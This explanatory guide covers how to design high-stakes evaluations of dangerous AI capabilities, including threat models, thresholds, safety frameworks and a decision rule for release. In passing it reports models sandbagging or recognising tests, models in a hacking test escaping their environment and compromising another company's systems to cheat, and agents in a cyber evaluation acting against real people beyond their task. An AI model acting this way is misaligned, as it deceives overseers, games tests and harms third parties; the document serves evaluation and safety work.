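# Designing high-stakes evaluations of AI capabilities

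## What is a high-stakes capability evaluation?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Developers run such tests all the time, mostly to find out whether a new model writes better code or solves harder mathematics than the last one, and a wrong result does them little harm. An evaluation is high-stakes when somebody will act on the result and an error could do serious damage. Examples include testing whether a chatbot could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or whether an AI agent (a model that uses software tools and acts by itself) could break into a company's network unaided. If the test misses a real danger, developers may release a harmful system. A false alarm can hold back a useful system, and Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) add in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that it can also erode the trust evaluators will need when a real danger turns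 up.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is concerned with harms on the scale of roughly tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or upheaval comparable to a war between states. It lists nine abilities worth testing for, including hacking, weapons acquisition, persuasion, deception and "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes its servers and pays for new ones. Developers have since concentrated on fewer abilities. Their policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

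### Capability, tendency and safeguards

An evaluation can test what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. These questions sound alike but need different tests. Suppose a tester asks a model for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure and the model declines. The refusal shows almost nothing about capability, because a model can withhold knowledge that it has. It is some evidence about the model's tendency, at least for that wording, and about its safeguards, at least against a person who asks once and gives up. In November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the related argument that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

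A capability evaluation therefore tries to keep the model from refusing. Evaluators use good prompts, suitable tools, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training to get the best performance the system can manage, a process called capability elicitation. An evaluation of tendency, which Shevlane and colleagues call an alignment evaluation, tests what the model does when left to choose, such as whether it pursues goals that nobody gave it or resists shutdown across a wide range of situations. In a safeguard test, people or programs attack the developer's filters, refusal training and monitoring to see what gets through.

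A system's inclinations and filters hardly matter for a particular harm if it entirely lacks the ability to cause it, but they become decisive once it has that ability. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming either misuse by people or misalignment (behaviour its makers did not intend). Gekker and colleagues similarly distinguish three kinds of risk. Absolute risk comes directly from the system, and marginal risk is what the system adds to the technology and information people already have. Residual risk is what remains with safeguards in place if nobody gets past them, which is a large assumption that a capability evaluation cannot support.

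Capability and tendency are harder to separate in practice than in theory. A model's tendency to do badly on purpose when it recognises a test (sandbagging) distorts the measurement of its capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A capability test can also expose a tendency. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test meant to measure only hacking ability had found a route out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the episode as a case of both dangerous capability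 and misalignment.

### The main terms

Threat modelling means setting out who could do harm with a system, to whom, and how. A threat model can be broad, for example that AI might give ordinary security experts abilities that only states have had. A harm scenario is one concrete version, with an actor, a target and a sequence of steps. In one example from Gekker and colleagues, an expert with a personal grudge uses an AI system to build malware on a par with Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and attacks a nuclear reactor with it. Usually, one step in a scenario stops most people today. If the system might remove that obstacle, the ability to do so is the bottleneck capability that evaluators need to test.

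CSIS describes an actor's ability to cause harm using a ladder and a gate. The ladder is the money, skill, equipment and access the actor can bring, and the gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for that actor. An AI system may add rungs to the ladder, but an explanation of uranium enrichment does not provide centrifuges, so the same model can help a novice little and a state laboratory a good deal. Uplift is the gain in a person's performance from using the system, compared with using only their other resources. Its size depends on what those resources are. OpenAI's framework, in the passage METR reproduces, measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so its figure would include any help earlier chatbots already gave, whereas a comparison with today's resources would leave that out. Two careful teams could therefore correctly report different uplift for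 the same model. Uplift also depends on the task. CSIS contrasts a study in which a model helped non-experts write a laboratory protocol with a trial in which AI made no significant difference to completing the laboratory work.

In expert red teaming, specialists probe a system as an adversary would, without a fixed script. Business Standard describes red teaming of safeguards, which uses misleading instructions, role-playing and repeated questioning. Red teaming for capabilities is broader. A biologist or professional hacker tries to get the most useful dangerous help the system can give and judges its quality. Before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, for instance, OpenAI and its red teamers tested the model's skill at cyber operations and its ability to purchase certain chemicals. Red teamers find problems that a fixed list of questions would miss, but what they find depends heavily on who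 they are, which makes it hard to compare one round with the next.

Someone then has to set a threshold for either risk or capability. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, in likelihood and severity, that is unacceptable. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which stated precautions are required. Gekker and colleagues prefer to rely mainly on capability thresholds, because experts can more easily agree on whether a result has crossed one. Experts could still disagree if the wording is vague. For example, Anthropic's policy, as METR quoted it in December 2025, set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons of mass destruction, which leaves room to dispute what counts as "significantly".

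A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking such thresholds to precautions. METR counted twelve companies with one by December 2025. All twelve policies described safeguards for released models, nine set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and only seven expressed an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. The last figure is the most worrying for evaluation, because a threshold gives little protection if nobody tries hard to find out whether a model has crossed it. Outsiders also have limited say in where thresholds are set. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the company's threat models without third-party validation. The policies also change. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, four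 of them dated between February and May 2026. An evaluation report that refers to "the threshold" should therefore state which version of the policy it means.

A safety case goes further than a framework by giving a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and stresses that engineers develop them from the start of a project to decommissioning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) breaks a safety case into argument, evidence, objective and scope. The objective must be an outcome rather than a process, because a developer could truthfully say "We tested the system with the best available methods" about a dangerous system. A capability evaluation can supply part of the evidence, most directly for the claim that a system is unable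 to cause the harm at all.

### Who runs the tests, and since when

Developers do much of the testing themselves because they know the model's design and have the deepest access to it. Shevlane and colleagues considered internal evaluation irreplaceable, though they also wanted outside researchers and auditors to be involved. Government institutes test models too. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute, which has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release, and its American counterpart, which has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since October 2026. The rest are independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in late 2026 OpenAI promised deep access to both of them and to two other firms, Transluce and Goodfire. The assignments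 it describes mostly concern alignment and monitoring (tendency and safeguards), so this kind of access does not by itself provide a second opinion on what the models can do.

The field took shape in 2023. Before GPT-4 and Claude were widely released, ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, tested whether they could proliferate on their own. In May, Shevlane and colleagues proposed regularly using tests for extreme risks to inform decisions about training, release and security. METR proposed that companies write policies built around such tests, and Anthropic published the first version of its own in September. In November, at the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK and the US each founded an AI safety institute. Japan followed in February 2024, and other governments did so later.

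At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to assess risks before deployment, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The leading companies have since made testing before release routine. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework. In the summer of 2026 the White House announced its own framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but chose not to release it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

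### The chain of design choices

Whoever plans a high-stakes evaluation has nine things to settle, and each choice narrows the ones after it.

| Link | What the planners settle |
|---|---|
| Decision | Who will use the result, and which choice depends on it |
| Harm | Who could hurt whom with the system, or what it could do by itself, and by which steps |
| Capability | Which step stops people today and might no longer do so |
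| Threshold | What level of performance would count as dangerous |
| People | Who designs the evaluation, who takes part and who checks it |
| Test | Questions, practical tasks, a trial with human participants, or some mixture |
| Protocol | The tools, time, money, number of attempts and scoring rules |
| Test safeguards | How to keep the evaluation itself from causing harm |
| Action | Who does what if the result crosses the threshold, and if it falls short |

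Gekker and colleagues work through the first four links with an invented case. An official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system, and worries that it would enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. Experts will interpret the results for the official, who cares only about the coming year and one country, so if that country has no nuclear plants, the evaluators don't need a nuclear scenario. The official then narrows the concern to insiders, developers employed at the infrastructure itself. Insiders can already program and know the site, so they don't need help with general coding or with scouting the target from outside. Their bottleneck is moving from one machine to others inside the network. As an illustrative threshold, they suppose code that does this and causes damage in 10% of attempts, which testers could check against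 the security products that the country's infrastructure must run. If the official had worried about outsiders instead, the evaluators would have needed a different test, and a pass on this one would have been little evidence about the risk.

The same assumptions about the attacker also affect who takes part in the evaluation and how it is run. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) suggests that a test modelled on a basic attacker might use only prompts, while one modelled on an expert could also involve retraining the model and adding elaborate supporting software. If the attackers of concern have money and months to work, a cheap evaluation lasting a few days may underestimate what they could do.

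Realistic tests can also cause harm, so safeguards belong in the plan from the start. The UK's AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring and rethought its test design before resuming most of the work.

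Nobody can fill in the whole chain perfectly before starting. Gekker and colleagues concede that listing every threat model in advance is often unfeasible, and they recommend revisiting the early links as work proceeds. Shevlane and colleagues count unknown threat models among the basic limits of the method. These limits are a good reason to keep some open-ended red teaming in any programme, but they don't justify a vague threshold. If people disagree about the threshold during design, they can still fix the test, but once the scores are in, they will tend to argue for the decision they already wanted.

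A test score is hard to act on without a harm scenario, a threshold and an action tied to that threshold. Suppose a model answers 85 of 100 multiple-choice virology questions correctly, practising virologists average 60, and a minister asks whether the developer should delay release. Without a harm scenario, nobody can answer. A trained virologist may gain little from the model, and a novice may fail at the bench however good the model's answers are. The questions may cover textbook knowledge that was never the obstacle to causing harm, and a right answer can come from understanding, elimination or a lucky guess. Without a threshold, two advisers can cite the same score and disagree about whether it is dangerous. If somebody had set a threshold of 80 but tied no action to it, the release would go ahead on schedule even though everyone agreed the model had crossed it, because no one had the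 job of stopping the release. If the plan had barred release at 80 or above until a trial with novices had reported, the minister would know what happens next, even if 80 later proved to be the wrong threshold.

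## Which decision should the result be able to change?

An evaluation is worth running only if at least one of its possible results would change what someone does. Doctors judge diagnostic tests the same way. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* says a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence the patient's treatment. Before choosing what to test, planners therefore need to know who will make the decision, by when, and among which options.

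### Who decides, by when, and among which options

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. Outside evaluators usually have no vote. The AI Security Institute states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements, so its results matter only if developers or ministers act on them. California may go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes proposals, published in November, that would let the state set baseline standards and order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. An official facing an emergency needs an answer within hours and can accept a cruder test than an official writing a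 permanent standard.

The decision also depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory that chooses how long to delay a new system's general release so that defenders can prepare. The laboratory weighs its own losses from delay against the defenders' welfare, so it can choose a shorter delay than would be best for society. A regulator with the same test result could reasonably decide differently.

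The decision's deadline limits what evaluators can do. An example protocol from ARC Evals aims to test a model's ability to cause harm autonomously, using a small team, a few million dollars and about a month of work. That might fit before a release, but decisions about training come sooner. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). A result that arrives after the run has continued can't change that decision, though it may help with the next one.

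The decision usually involves more options than releasing a model or withholding it, and each option needs different evidence. OpenAI's advisory group can approve deployment, request further evaluation or request stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. ARC Evals separates four actions that a score could govern: possessing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), using the model internally, deploying it, and building an improved version.

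| Option | What the planners need evidence about |
|---|---|
| Public release | Whether the capability is absent or, failing that, whether the safeguards hold |
| Release of the weights | What outsiders could do after retraining the model and removing its safeguards |
| Limited release | Whether vetting and access controls keep the system from people who would misuse it |
| Stronger security | What a thief could do with a stolen copy |
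| Pause in training | What the next version could do, and whether the developer can contain it |
| More testing | Whether another result could arrive in time and change the choice |

For example, a developer deciding only whether to buy better security learns little from testing its chat filters, because a thief could run the stolen model without them.

### The decision rule

A developer can make two costly errors. It can release a system that has the dangerous capability, with a loss of L, or restrict a system that lacks it, with a loss of C. If p is the probability that the capability is present, release has an expected cost of p × L and restriction has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Restriction is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

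p > C / (C + L)

With L = 100 and C = 1, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The developer should restrict a system even when it is 98% sure that the system is safe, because failing to restrict a dangerous system is a hundred times worse than restricting a safe one. Only the ratio of L to C matters, so both can be measured in lives, dollars or any other common unit.

L is smaller than the damage from the worst imaginable attack, since a capable attacker may never use a dangerous system. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the expected harm from misuse by multiplying the yearly number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success, then subtracting the harm expected without AI. They multiply the result by a factor for how widely the developer releases the system, which is 1 for public access, below 1 for gated access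 and can exceed 1 for open weights. C covers the benefits that users go without and the burden of precautions that turn out to be needless. That burden can be large. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

The rule has the same form as one the physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced for deciding whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, compared thresholds calculated this way with those doctors gave when asked directly. The calculated thresholds were mostly 2–3%, while doctors said they would wait to treat until tuberculosis was 20–50% likely. The doctors' estimates of the separate risks were close to those in the literature, so the gap seems to come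 from how they combined the risks into one threshold. Some of it may reflect factors the formula omits, such as regret at harming a patient through needless treatment. Even so, a gap of that size is a good reason for AI developers to calculate a threshold before trusting their instincts about what counts as "unlikely enough".

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a model has a 10% chance of having the dangerous capability before testing (the prior probability). L is 100, C is 1, and the test wrongly flags 10% of safe models. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 would be safe.

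If the test detects 80% of dangerous models, it flags 80 of the 100 and misses 20. It also flags 90 safe models and clears the other 810. Of the 830 models with a clean result, 20 are dangerous, or 2.4%. A clean result therefore cuts the probability of danger by three quarters, but 2.4% is still above the 1% threshold, so the developer should restrict the system. After a flag the probability is 47%, so the developer should restrict it then too. The test has no value for this decision because neither result would change it.

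Releasing the models that test clean would be worse than skipping the test and restricting all 1,000. Restricting them all gives a loss of 900, one for each safe model, or 0.90 per model. Releasing the 830 that test clean gives a loss of 2,000 from the 20 dangerous models the test missed, plus 90 from the safe models it flagged. The total is 2,090, or 2.09 per model.

The test must detect enough dangerous models that releasing the models it clears avoids more loss than it causes. Clearing 810 safe models avoids a loss of 810, and each missed dangerous model causes a loss of 100, so the test can miss at most about eight of every hundred dangerous models. Detection must therefore exceed about 92% before a clean result can justify release. At 95%, the test misses five dangerous models, for a loss of 500, and flags 90 safe ones, for a loss of 90. The expected loss falls from 0.90 per model to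 0.59.

The difference, 0.31, is the value of information: the expected cost of the best decision without the test, minus the expected cost when the decider sees the result first and then picks the best action. If d is the share of dangerous models the test detects and f is the share of safe models it flags, then for a developer that would otherwise restrict, the value is

(1 − p)(1 − f)C − p(1 − d)L

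or zero if that comes out negative. A perfect test would be worth 0.90 here, so no evaluation of this system, however elaborate, could be worth more. The developer should also subtract what the test costs, including delay. If testing held up a safe system long enough to lose 0.31, even the 95% test would not be worth running for this decision.

The detection rate a developer needs rises quickly with the loss from wrongful release.

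| L, if C = 1 | Restrict when the probability exceeds | Detection needed before a clean result justifies release |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 9.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 99.9% |

Adding an option can make a useless test useful. Suppose the developer could also release the system to vetted users only. The loss would then be 10 if the system is dangerous. If it is safe, the loss would be 0.3, because everyone else goes without it. The developer can now use the 80% test by restricting the system if it is flagged and giving it a limited release if it is not, which reduces the expected loss from 0.90 to 0.53. The new option also makes full release harder to justify. Full release is now the best choice only when the probability of danger is below about 0.3%, and that probability is still 0.6% after a clean result from the 95% test. Planners who don't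 consider limited release may therefore reject a test they could have used, or release more widely than they should.

### Ruling a capability out and establishing that it is present

Under the rule, a developer restricts a system when it cannot get the probability that the system has the capability below 1%. In the example, 90 of the 185 models flagged by the 95% test are safe, so a flag raises that probability to only 51%. This is more than enough to restrict the system but far too little to tell the public or a regulator that it has the capability, which is a much stronger claim.

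The test needs different improvements depending on whether evaluators want to rule a capability out or establish that it is present. If they cut false alarms from 10% to 1%, a flag means a 91% chance that the capability is present. The same improvement barely helps rule it out, since the detection rate needed for release falls only from about 92% to 91%. Evaluators must reduce misses to rule a capability out, so they need strong capability elicitation. Establishing that it is present requires realistic tasks and a check that the model did not succeed by cheating or remembering the answer.

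OpenAI faced both questions with its Astra model in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, early results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had not yet classified the model, but it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It gathered more evidence before concluding that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. Taking precautions in August was consistent with the rule, and would have been even if later tests had shown that Astra did not meet the threshold.

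Many researchers doubt that tests can rule out a capability. Barnett and Thiergart, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), argue that evaluations can show what a system can do but cannot set an upper limit, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out its best performance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also judges current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that a system that knows which inputs its evaluator cannot tell apart can pass for a weaker system by answering as though it could not tell them apart either. An evaluator can use two systems' answers to prove that they differ, but not that they are the same.

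These arguments rule out proof that a model is safe. A decision needs only a low enough probability that it is dangerous, but the developer still has to know how often its test misses dangerous models. Tuberculosis researchers can measure a rapid test's misses by comparing it with a laboratory culture, and de Rooij and colleagues report detection rates of 73–91% on that basis. AI evaluators have no set of models known to be dangerous on which to count misses. A detection rate such as 95% is therefore mostly a judgement about elicitation, and it is probably the least reliable number in the calculation.

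The problem is less severe for misuse. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, evaluators then need to consider only what people could get the system to do, whereas a misaligned system acting by itself might use abilities that no tester had found. A wide margin also helps. ARC Evals used a scale that roughly measures the length of task a model can handle, and thought substantial catastrophic risk unlikely if a model scored below one hour, even allowing for some further scaling. Today's leading models handle much longer tasks, so their developers cannot rely on that margin.

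### Putting numbers on a catastrophe

The rule needs only the ratio of the harm from wrongful release to the harm from wrongful restriction, so it can be used even if, as critics often object, nobody can put a number on the harm of a pandemic. Anyone who makes the decision already acts on such a ratio. A developer that releases after a clean result from the 80% test, with a 2.4% chance of danger remaining, acts as if wrongful release were at most about 40 times as bad as wrongful restriction. If the developer writes that ratio down, other people can dispute it.

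Regulators in other industries already set numerical limits on deadly risks. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite an American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Similar limits for AI would depend on risk estimates that Koessler and colleagues call highly unreliable.

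Some people reject the trade-off. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this view to the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable whatever the benefits. In the formula, this means raising L without limit, so the threshold falls to zero and no test that can miss a danger justifies release. A worst-case rule, under which the developer picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, also leads to restriction whatever the test shows. Restricting regardless of the result is sensible for a biological weapon, because the world loses little by banning it. For general-purpose AI, the same policy would forbid every release, because nobody can reduce the probability of danger to exactly zero. It also ignores the possibility that withholding a system could lead to deaths.

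Jackson and colleagues describe a compromise, proposed by Touzet and colleagues, that combines firm guarantees against a few categorically unacceptable events with probabilities for everything else. This is more workable than using only guarantees or only probabilities, but a developer must still find out whether a given system could cause one of the forbidden events, and can wrongly conclude either that it could or that it couldn't.

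Another objection is that the prior is arbitrary, as the 10% in the example is. Planners can respond by checking which priors would allow a test to change the decision. For the 95% test, the range is about 0.1% to 15%. For the 80% test, the upper limit drops to about 4%. Two experts who put the prior at 5% and 12% would therefore agree that the 80% test is useless for deciding on full release and that the 95% test is worth having. Medical tests have the same kind of range. For an unstable hospital patient with HIV and possible tuberculosis, one study that de Rooij and colleagues review put the treatment threshold at 3.4%, and a rapid test could change the decision for any prior between 0.08% and 23%.

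Planners can vary several numbers at once, which is called sensitivity analysis. If the prior could be anywhere from 5% to 20% and L anywhere from 50 to 200, the detection rate needed for release runs from 66% to 98%. A cautious planner would apply the worst-case rule within those ranges and require 98%. This is much less drastic than applying the rule to every conceivable outcome, and a good enough test can still change the decision.

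The ranges can be too wide to support a decision. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion in yearly global damage, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. They treat their values for attack volumes, success rates and release conditions as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold. A biosecurity planner can still use the decision rule to find which missing number matters most, but presenting its output as a measured level of risk would be dishonest.

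### Fixed rules or discretion

A developer can commit in advance to what it will do after each result, or decide after seeing the scores. Koessler and colleagues expect risk thresholds set in advance to prevent motivated reasoning, but warn that they also create an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. They conclude that thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve.

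There is a good case for giving developers discretion over how to respond when the test is crude. ARC Evals intended its protocol as a conservative early warning, and recommended that developers who cross a threshold should often pause and build better tests before taking expensive precautions that may prove unnecessary. The decision rule supports this. If a short pause causes a loss of only 0.1 when the system is safe, it is worthwhile once the probability that the system is dangerous reaches 0.1%, whereas a precaution with a loss of 10 requires a probability of about 9%. ARC Evals also recognised that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to give the answer it wanted, so it called for independent experts to scrutinise any revised evaluation.

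Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra had neared the critical threshold. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that changes its rules as a model approaches them has learned something or is making room for a release. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had also reserved the option to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not increase. This has some logic, because a release adds less harm when attackers already have an equally dangerous system. But if every developer may relax its rules when another does, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

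In the example, a committee loses 1 if it wrongly adds a restriction and 100 if it wrongly lifts one. This suggests that people should have the discretion to tighten restrictions on a hunch, but that rules should require new evidence and outside review before they relax them. A committee that overrides a restriction has to be right more than 99% of the time to break even, and it is hard to see how any committee could show such a record.

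The fixed part of the plan should also cover unclear results, since those leave the most room for argument. Under ARC Evals' protocol, a developer that needs but lacks 95% confidence that its model is below a threshold must either run more tests or treat the model as above it.

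## How are the domain, the harm and the danger level chosen?

The decision rule starts from the probability that a system has "the dangerous capability", so planners must first define that capability and the level at which it becomes dangerous. They usually begin with a broad domain such as biology and narrow it to a harm scenario, a bottleneck capability and a threshold. Mistakes in these choices are hard to notice later, because a careful test of the wrong capability still produces a convincing result.

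### Choosing a domain

In its framework of April 2025, OpenAI gives five criteria for the domains it tests most closely:

- The harm is plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path to it from the capability.
- It is measurable, meaning that evaluators have, or could build, tests that closely track the potential for it.
- It is severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
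- It is net new, meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of about 2021.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way to put it right.

Three domains currently pass: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the use of AI to speed up AI research). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the framework dates from 2023, and OpenAI was already rewriting it when it applied the existing thresholds to its Astra model in September 2026.

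The speed of a harm matters because it determines whether a developer can learn from experience. If a harm builds up slowly and people can undo it, the developer can release the system, watch how people use it and fix problems as they appear. The developer can't do that with an engineered pandemic, so testing in advance matters much more.

Requiring a harm to be new stops evaluators from blaming AI for what people can already do with a search engine. The fixed date is useful because, if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before it, small increases in help could add up over many releases and make novices dangerous without any single model failing the test.

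The definition of severe harm varies a lot between policies. California's Senate Bill 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under Californian law but fall well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

OpenAI also keeps a list of "research categories", which could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, self-replication, sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards. A nuclear explosion would be severe and sudden, but it is difficult to test whether a model could help cause one. OpenAI mentions the complexity of handling classified information, and an evaluator without clearance may be unable to check whether a model's answer is right.

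The three domains that pass still differ in what evaluators can see.

| Domain | Possible consequence | Likely bottleneck capability | What evaluators can observe safely | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | More frequent attacks with known agents, or a new pathogen that kills millions | For a novice, practical laboratory skill; for an expert, designing something new | Answers to troubleshooting questions, plans, and laboratory work on surrogate tasks | Virologists, chemists and weapons specialists with bench experience |
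| Cyber attack | Damage to industrial or military systems, or far more attacks at once | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems without guidance | Nearly the whole attack, on an isolated copy of a network | Professional hackers and the people who defend such systems |
| Automated AI research | Capabilities that grow faster than people can oversee them | Choosing and completing research without human direction | Performance on real research tasks, and the developer's own pace of progress | AI researchers, though those with the best access work for the developers |

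A cyber evaluator can observe almost the entire scenario, and a computer can often check whether the attack worked. Biology evaluators have to stop well short of a weapon and infer the rest from surrogate tasks, which are harmless but need the same skills. The steps they leave out may be the ones at which most people fail. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* draws on research which found that past weapons programmes were held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and can't get from reading.

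AI research fits the criteria least well, because faster research doesn't directly kill anyone. OpenAI includes it because a major acceleration could outpace the company's ability to identify new risks and keep control of the system. The harm would therefore come from capabilities that don't exist yet, which makes the scenario hard to write. But the acceleration may have begun by the time a clearer scenario is available.

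### From harm scenario to threshold

Gekker and colleagues recommend starting with a harm scenario within the domain and identifying the capabilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker. A capability can be critical because lacking it stops attackers today, because it is the hardest part of the work, or because it lets them operate on a much larger scale. Evaluators looking for bottlenecks can easily overlook scale. A fraudster can already write one convincing email to a company's accountant, but a system that writes a hundred thousand, each tailored to its reader, could do far more damage.

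Setting a danger threshold takes careful reasoning, as the example of software developers who attack the infrastructure they work for shows. In this example, a system is dangerous if it can produce code that moves from machine to machine inside the network and causes damage in 10% of attempts. Wiping the server that the code runs on counts as damage. Code that basic security products would catch probably does no harm in a monitored network, so the system's code would have to get past the products that operators use now or will install within the year. The test can report more than a pass or a fail because experts will interpret the results for the official.

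This threshold is easy to measure because a tester only has to check whether a server still holds its data. It is a weaker stand-in for the harm the official fears, because a power company that restores one server from a backup may keep supplying electricity. The 10% also needs justifying. If an insider's first failure sets off an alarm and leads to an arrest, 10% means one success for every ten insiders who try. If the insider can practise on a copy of the network until the code works, a 2% success rate might be dangerous enough.

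Gekker and colleagues also advise testing somewhat below the threshold. If every task is at the threshold, each release may score close to zero until one crosses it, so the developer gets no warning.

Planners also have to decide how broadly to define a capability. Finding software flaws could count as one capability, or each type of flaw could count separately. Suppose a model finds 60% of the flaws of one type and none of nine other types. Its average across all ten types is 6%, which looks harmless, but an attacker may need only one flaw. A broad definition is therefore safe only if evaluators report the result for each part as well as the average.

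Gekker and colleagues wrote their paper at Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, which builds evaluations for governments and AI organisations. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* recommends the same steps to the firm's clients. The authors know the practical problems well, but they also have a commercial interest in a method that tends to call for custom-built tests. The order of the steps makes sense even without experimental validation, because nobody can set a threshold for a capability they haven't named. But the claim that the method leads to better evaluations still rests mostly on the authors' experience, and they call experimental validation of their guidelines valuable future work.

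### The attacker's skill, money and time

Two evaluators can test the same model for the same harm and disagree because they assume different attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's capstone by James Zhang at Tsinghua University, tries to make those assumptions explicit. Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the domain, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. Money, for instance, ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months.

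An attacker's existing skill affects which tasks are worth testing and who should attempt them. In one of Zhang's profiles, a radicalised microbiology researcher works alone for several months, with access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000. This person already knows the science, so a quiz would mostly measure help they don't need. Zhang suggests recruiting participants with doctoral training or more and prioritising planning tasks. In an automated test, evaluators can give the model the steps that the attacker could complete unaided, because the model may otherwise fail at a step where the attacker wouldn't have asked for help.

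Zhang's other profile is a criminal group of five people who have between $50,000 and $1 million and want to be paid within a week. They use AI tools well but know little about their target. For this group, evaluators should measure whether the model speeds up research on the target and lowers the expertise needed for particular attacks. Evaluators who described both the researcher and the group as "moderately capable" might use the same test for both.

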